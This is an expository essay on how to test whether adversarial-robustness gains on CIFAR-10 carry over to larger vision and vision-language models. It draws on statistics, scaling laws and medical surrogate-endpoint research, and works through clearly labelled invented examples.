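A CIFAR-10 score supports conclusions about small images from ten classes and the attacks tried on them. Any wider conclusion needs extra assumptions, most of which researchers can test. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt a four-step procedure from psychological testing: define the conclusion, list the conditions that would make it valid, gather evidence for and against each condition, and narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence. They apply it to the belief that ImageNet measures progress in image classification. The evidence supports using ImageNet to rank models but not to predict their accuracy elsewhere.

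The procedure below does the same for robustness. Its steps run roughly from least to most demanding, and each has a possible result that should stop the claim from being extended.

### State the claim and the target

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat small experiments as attempts to estimate the effect of a change at a larger scale. They define that effect as

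τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where ψ is the training recipe, including the architecture and the data, a is the change to the recipe, ∅ is no change, and y is the outcome. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, y is robust accuracy and τ is the number of points gained. Extending the result means making a claim about a different ψ, and often about a different y, such as the quality of captions under attack.

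Each kind of claim needs its own test on the target system.

| Claim | What must be true of the target | Result that stops the extension |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Its robust accuracy is within a stated margin of the CIFAR-10 figure | The difference is larger than the margin |
| Ranking | Methods keep their order | Methods that clearly differ change places |
| Effect | The system does better with the method than without it | The gain is zero, negative or too small to matter |
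| Explanation | Removing the suspected cause makes attacks fail more often | Removing it makes no difference |

Before testing, researchers should also write down the target's threat model, what counts as a failure and the smallest gain worth having. If they can't agree on what counts as a failure, they shouldn't extend the claim, because no experiment could prove it wrong.

### Confirm the CIFAR-10 result

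The next step is for someone other than the method's developers to test it with an adaptive attack. Croce and colleagues describe a defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%. They then ran Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses no gradients, from 30 random starts instead of one, and the figure fell to 7.40%.

AutoAttack now prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks, since this suggests that the gradients are misleading. A defence that triggers no warning still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack, as the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence showed.

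The evaluator should attack the baseline as hard as the defended model, because the claim is about the difference in robustness between them. The claim should be extended to other models only if the defended model is still more robust under these attacks.

### How many test images are enough

If a network has a true robust accuracy of p and the test uses n randomly chosen images, the standard error of the measured score is

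√(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of measured scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. The table gives the figures for p = 60%.

| Test images | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | ±1.4 |
| 500 | 2.2 points | ±4.3 |
| 25 | 9.8 points | ±19.2 |

A five-point lead is convincing when measured on 10,000 images but meaningless on 25. On 500 images, whether the lead is convincing depends on how the researchers make the comparison. If one network scores 65% and another 60%, each on its own random set of 500 images, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 11 points.

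Testing both networks on the same images is much more precise. If b images are robust only with the new method and c only with the old one, the gain is (b − c)/n and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With b = 35, c = 10 and n = 500, the gain is again five points, but the standard error is 1.3 points and the interval runs from 2.4 to 7.6.

These formulas cover only the error from the choice of test images. Training the same network again from different random weights also changes its score, so researchers should train several pairs of the networks being compared. Choosing the best of many variants also exaggerates the gain. If a team tries 20 variants that make no real difference, and each measured gain has an independent standard error of 0.5 points, the best one will appear to gain about 0.9 points on average. Retraining the chosen variant removes most of this false gain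 if it came from random variation in training, but fresh test images are needed if the variant happened to suit the old ones.

### Change one factor at a time

A network for CIFAR-10 differs from a large vision model in number of classes, image size, training data and number of parameters. Moving a method straight from one to the other would show whether it still works, but not which of these differences caused a failure.

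Researchers can use CIFAR-100 to test the effect of more classes at the same image size, though it also has fewer images per class. For image size, *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) trained networks on CIFAR images enlarged to ImageNet size. Enlarging an image adds no detail, so researchers should also use real high-resolution photographs and compare results on the originals and on shrunken copies. They can test the effect of data by adding generated images, and the effect of network size by training a wider or deeper version. Each test should include networks trained with and without the robustness method. Researchers should keep the perturbation budget the same throughout or treat it as a separate factor.

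*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) shows that comparing networks that differ in both robustness and accuracy can hide how well accuracy predicts transfer. The paper retrained ImageNet networks on other datasets and measured their clean accuracy there. ImageNet accuracy explained 79% of the variation in CIFAR-10 accuracy among the six ordinary architectures, and 97% among the six adversarially trained ones. This relationship does not appear when an ordinary network is compared with an adversarially trained version of the same architecture. The ordinary network had 77.37% accuracy on ImageNet and reached 97.84% on CIFAR-10, while the adversarially trained one had only 66.12% on ImageNet but reached 98.67% on CIFAR-10.

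Testing one change at a time can also miss combinations that matter. For example, heavy augmentation helped a ConvNeXt on ImageNet only after the model had been trained on clean images. Researchers should therefore test each change alone and then test the combination that the target system uses.

A claim is not extended to the target setting if the robustness gain disappears or reverses as a factor moves towards its value in that setting. If the gain only shrinks, the claim is extended with a smaller gain.

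### Test the target, then the product

Vision-language models should be tested with pictures and text, and language models with attacks made of real text. The test should use the same method and measure of success as the claim. König and colleagues give an example from privacy research, where many teams fine-tune a finished model on private data for several passes instead of including the data in its original training. Repeated passes make the model memorise more, so these experiments tend to overestimate how much private data leaks. Robustness research carries a similar risk, since short adversarial fine-tuning of an encoder and long adversarial pretraining gave very different results inside LLaVA.

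The extension stops if the target gains less than the amount fixed at the start, or if it gains only against a weak attack.

A claim about a product needs a test of that product with its usual filters, tools and number of attempts, and a record of the version and date tested. The test should check whether the benefit disappears because the filters already stop the same attacks, and whether the product refuses many more harmless requests.

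### An invented claim, worked through

Suppose a team announces that its training method "adds five points". The numbers in this example are invented. The team wants to use the method for the image encoder of a vision-language model and then sell the model in a product. It makes an effect claim and decides that the smallest gain worth having is one point.

| Test | Without the method | With it | Gain in points |
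|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, the team's own AutoAttack run | 60.0% | 65.0% | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, independent adaptive attack | 59.8% | 63.2% | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32.0% | 34.9% | 2.9 |
| Ten ImageNet classes at 32 pixels | 48.0% | 51.1% | 3.1 |
| The same pictures at 224 pixels | 61.0% | 63.8% | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, larger network | 61.9% | 65.0% | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 million generated images added | 70.0% | 71.3% | 1.3 |
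| Vision-language model, questions answered under attack | 30.0% | 31.2% | 1.2 |
| Product, scenarios that withstand 15 attempts | 91.0% | 91.5% | 0.5 |

The adaptive attack removes almost a third of the gain, leaving 3.4 percentage points. Of the 10,000 images, 900 are robust only with the method and 560 only without it, which gives a standard error of 0.4 points. Across five retrained pairs of networks, the gain ranges from 2.8 to 3.9 points. The method works on CIFAR-10, but the claim is now that it adds about three and a half points.

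More classes, larger images and a larger network hardly change the method's gain, but extra training data cuts it to 1.3 points. The method may be compensating for a shortage of images, so it would probably help less with an encoder that has already trained on a billion of them.

The team first tests the method on the vision-language model with 500 questions. The model answers 40 of them correctly only with the method and 34 correctly only without it, a gain of 1.2 points with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 4.6. Because the interval includes zero, this result doesn't establish whether the method helps. On 5,000 questions, the counts are 400 and 340. The gain is still 1.2 points, but the interval narrows to 0.1 to 2.3. The method probably helps this model a little, but the gain may be smaller than the full point the team wanted.

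The product test covers 400 scenarios. In 20 of them, the product withstands every attack attempt only with the method, and in 18 only without it. The confidence interval for the gain runs from −2.5 to 3.5 percentage points, so the claim is not extended to the product. The test doesn't refute the claim, but if the true gain is half a point, showing that it is above zero would take about 15,000 scenarios.

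### Validating CIFAR-10 as a proxy

Few teams have the resources to test every method on the target model. They could skip those tests if CIFAR-10 were a valid proxy, meaning that gains on CIFAR-10 reliably predicted gains on the target model.

Medicine has the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcomes patients care about. They save time, since a trial that measures blood pressure finishes years before one that counts deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed the danger. Patients with many premature heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress those heartbeats. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the trial assigned 1,498 such patients to one of two drugs or a placebo. It ended early because patients on the drugs died at 2.5 times the rate of those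 on the placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the premature heartbeats.

*Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* (Taylor, Heerspink and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels of evidence for a surrogate. The weakest is a plausible biological link. The next is a correlation between the surrogate and the outcome across patients. The heartbeat surrogate in CAST had this correlation. The strongest is a correlation between treatment effects, meaning that treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for medical researchers, recommends reporting both kinds of correlation.

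For robustness, the equivalent of a patient-level correlation is that networks with high CIFAR-10 scores also score highly on the target. An invented example shows why this isn't enough. Small, medium and large networks have robust accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% on CIFAR-10 and 30%, 40% and 50% on the target. A new method raises each CIFAR-10 score by five points and lowers each target score by two. Across all six networks, three with the method and three without, the two sets of scores still have a correlation of 0.91, because network size affects both. Anyone who chose the method by its CIFAR-10 score would lower robust accuracy on the target.

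A model's age can confound comparisons, as network size can. König and colleagues point out that newer language models tend to have both newer architectures and training data better suited to the benchmarks, so a leaderboard can't show which of the two caused an improvement. Newer RobustBench entries also often combine a new method with more data or a larger network.

Comparing gains avoids much of this. In medicine, as *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* explains, each randomised trial supplies one point on a graph, with the change in the surrogate on one axis and the change in the outcome on the other. For CIFAR-10, each robustness method would supply one point, and researchers would fit the line

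gain on target = a + b × gain on CIFAR-10

Each gain is the difference between a system's score with the method and its score without it. The slope b is the gain on the target, in points, associated with a one-point gain on CIFAR-10. The intercept a should be near zero, since a method that yields no gain on CIFAR-10 should yield little on the target.

Such a relationship can be very strong. Taylor and colleagues report on 66 trials of kidney treatments, using the yearly decline in the kidneys' filtration rate as the surrogate. The treatments' effects on this decline predicted their effects on kidney failure and related outcomes with an R² of 0.97. A treatment that slowed the decline by an extra 0.75 units a year lowered the rate of these outcomes by 23% on average. The intercept was close to zero.

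The line also gives a surrogate threshold effect, the smallest gain on the surrogate that predicts a real gain on the outcome. Suppose, in another invented example, that target gains follow 0.6 × (CIFAR-10 gain) − 0.5, and that 95% of methods fall within two points of the line. A method would need to gain about 4.2 points on CIFAR-10 for its predicted range on the target to be entirely above zero.

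A valid surrogate for one kind of treatment may fail for another. LDL cholesterol is a good predictor of how statins affect deaths from heart disease, but it seems to work less well for fibrates, another class of drug. Similarly, a line fitted to variants of adversarial training would be weak evidence about a defence that cleans the image before classifying it.

### How many methods are enough

Germany's institute for assessing medical treatments counts a correlation between treatment effects as high if it is at least 0.85. *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival* applies that threshold to the lower end of the 95% interval, a much stricter test. The paper's analysis of 11 cancer trials with 9,927 patients gave an R² of 0.69, with an interval from 0.39 to 0.87, which includes both weak and strong relationships.

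Robustness studies often compare fewer than 11 methods. An approximate interval for a correlation r across n methods comes from converting it to

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For a rank correlation of 0.7 across eight methods, z is 0.867 and its standard error is 0.447, so the interval for z runs from −0.01 to 1.74. Converted back, the correlation lies between −0.01 and 0.94. Eight methods therefore can't distinguish a nearly perfect proxy from a useless one. To put the lower end of the interval above 0.85, a study would need about 15 methods if it measured a correlation of 0.95, and 86 if it measured 0.9.

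Even these numbers assume that the methods are independent. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026), a study of how to choose proxy metrics for experiments on a consumer platform, compared 69 candidates, 55 of them combinations of the same 14 basic metrics. It warns that this overlap makes its intervals too narrow. With only the 14 basic metrics, its main result shrank to about three quarters of its size and could have been due to chance. Most methods on RobustBench are variants of adversarial training, and many share the same extra data, so 15 of them may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent methods.

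The leaderboard can't supply enough pairs because few of its models have a close counterpart on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The three changes compared earlier on both datasets (a larger transformer, longer training and more images) are also too few. The correlation between their gains is −0.67, but a confidence interval can't be calculated because the standard error involves division by zero when n = 3.

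Researchers who only need to choose the better of two methods can use a simpler measure. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines "decision accuracy" as the share of method pairs whose order is the same on small and large models. With eight methods there are 28 pairs, and if 22 keep their order, decision accuracy is 79%, compared with 50% for guessing. Pairs with nearly equal scores are the most likely to swap, so a study should report how far apart the methods' scores were.

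### Studies of progress on other benchmarks

The best evidence on whether benchmark gains carry over concerns clean accuracy. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 ImageNet networks, with accuracies between 57% and 83%, on each of six practical tasks. The table gives the results for networks above 70% on ImageNet. The slope is the points gained on the task, on a scale from 0 to 100, per extra point on ImageNet.

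| Task | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Proteins in microscope images | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Melanoma | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava leaf disease | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Diabetic eye disease | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Land use in satellite images | 0.00 | 0.05 |

Networks that scored ten points higher on ImageNet scored about three points higher on the protein task and almost no higher on four of the other tasks. The correlations are uncertain because the study tested so few networks. It also compares the scores of different architectures, which is weaker evidence than comparing gains from single changes. But Fang and colleagues carefully tuned the training of every network, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the results.

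When networks with higher ImageNet accuracy do no better on a target dataset, either the improvement failed to transfer or the target scores were already near their ceiling. On the satellite images, every network above 60% on ImageNet already scored over 98.5%, which left almost no room for improvement. On the eye disease task there was plenty of room, because stronger augmentation alone added about three points on the same scale, while better ImageNet architectures added nothing. Researchers need a strong result on the target from some other method before they can tell which explanation applies.

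When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy on it did rise with accuracy on ImageNet. They suggest that ImageNet accuracy predicts results on other web images, such as CIFAR-10, better than on microscope or clinical images. For *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different from it, and trained well-known architectures on it from scratch. The architectures ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet, and their improvements over earlier architectures were strongly correlated across the two datasets.

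A benchmark can also become a less reliable proxy as models improve. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared accuracy on the original ImageNet labels with accuracy on more careful ones. The two rose together among the less accurate half of the models, but the relationship weakened among the best models. CIFAR-10 robustness could likewise become a less reliable proxy as scores approach the level, perhaps near 90%, at which attacks change what people see in the image.

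None of these studies measured robust accuracy. To test robustness in the same way, researchers would use each of 15 or more distinct methods to train models on both CIFAR-10 and the target, with a matched baseline for each. As in the cancer analysis, they could also leave out one method at a time, fit the line to the others and check whether it predicts the omitted method's gain.

### Predicting a larger model in advance

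Scaling laws offer another way to predict a large model's behavior from small experiments. König and colleagues point out that a scaling law is itself a claim that results on small models extend to large ones, and that small models alone can't confirm it. The proper test is to fit the law on small models, publish a prediction for a larger one, and only then train and measure the larger model.

Suppose networks with 10, 40 and 160 million parameters have robust error rates of 50%, 40% and 35%. These figures are invented. One formula that fits them is

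error = 30% + 20% × (N / 10 million)^(−1/2)

where N is the number of parameters. It passes exactly through all three points, but any curve of this type with three adjustable numbers can usually be made to do so, and the good fit is therefore no evidence. A simpler power law that falls towards zero instead of 30% fits nearly as well. For a network of 640 million parameters, the first formula predicts a robust accuracy of 67.5% and the second 71.2%. On 10,000 test images the standard error is about 0.5 points, so one more network would decide between them.

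To predict the effect of a method, researchers need one curve with it and one without. If the method lowers the 20% in the formula to 15% but leaves the 30% unchanged, it gains 5 points at 10 million parameters, 2.5 at 40 million and 1.25 at 160 million. At 640 million it would gain only 0.6, so a method that is useful on small networks can have almost no benefit on large ones.

König and colleagues cite a team that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter language model from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But they also cite several findings that such scaling laws hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. By that standard, a law fitted to CIFAR-10 networks should not be expected to hold for ImageNet networks, let alone chatbots.

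More elaborate formulas don't always help. *DataDecide* (2025) used small language models to choose training data for larger ones and tried eight versions of a scaling law. None led to better choices for the same computation than ranking the datasets using models of one small size. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) came closer to the stronger test by fitting the relationship between small and large models on one dataset and using it to predict the large model's results on another.

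### The case for CIFAR-10 as a first filter

CIFAR-10 can be worth using even if it predicts gains on the target model only roughly. Training on it takes far less computation than training on ImageNet, its 10,000 test images give a precise score, and many people have already attacked the standard baselines.

Suppose a laboratory has 40 ideas, 8 of which would work on the target, and a target test costs a thousand times as much as a CIFAR-10 test. If 7 of the 8 good ideas and 8 of the 32 poor ones pass the CIFAR-10 test, the laboratory runs 15 target tests instead of 40. This saves more than 60% of the cost of testing but misses one good idea.

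Whether failure on CIFAR-10 is more informative than success depends on how many good ideas the filter rejects. It is more informative in the example, and people often argue that it is in general, because a method that can't protect small images is unlikely to protect anything harder. The second column below shows the case where half of the good ideas work only at scale. All the numbers are again invented.

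| | One good idea in eight fails on CIFAR-10 | Four good ideas in eight fail on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an idea is good before the test | 20% | 20% |
| After it passes | 47% | 33% |
| After it fails | 4% | 14% |

Failing the first filter divides the odds that an idea is good by 6, while passing it multiplies them by only 3.5. Failing the second divides the odds by 1.5 and passing it doubles them, so a pass is now more informative than a failure.

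A laboratory that used CIFAR-10 as a filter could reject robustness methods that work on larger models. It could have rejected AdvXL, the convolutional first stage for ImageNet transformers and, before training on generated images became common, vision transformers.

If an adaptive attack defeats a defence on CIFAR-10 by getting around its hidden gradients, that failure deserves much more weight than a finding that a method gives no gain. The same attack has a good chance of working on larger images, where an attacker has more values to change.

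The settings of a small experiment also affect whether its results carry over to large models. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) used small language models to rank sets of training data. At standard learning rates, the correlation between their rankings and those of large models was below 0.75. With much smaller learning rates, it rose above 0.92. An idea that fails in a small experiment may have failed only because of how the researchers ran it.

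A score of zero can also hide useful information. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) found that small language models did no better than guessing on two tasks, but their losses correlated highly with those of large models. For a CIFAR-10 network with no robust accuracy at 8/255, researchers can record the smallest perturbation that fools it and check whether a method makes that perturbation larger.

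According to the review of flecainide, doctors extended CAST's negative result from patients with a recent heart attack to people with many other heart conditions, without direct evidence. A negative result on CIFAR-10 likewise applies to the conditions of the test, and extending it to web-scale training needs as much evidence as extending a positive one.

A laboratory can estimate how many good ideas its own filter loses by running a few randomly chosen rejected ideas on the target test. If five all fail, that is only weak evidence that the filter loses few, because up to 45% of the rejects could still be good. Thirty failures in a row would lower that limit to about 10%.
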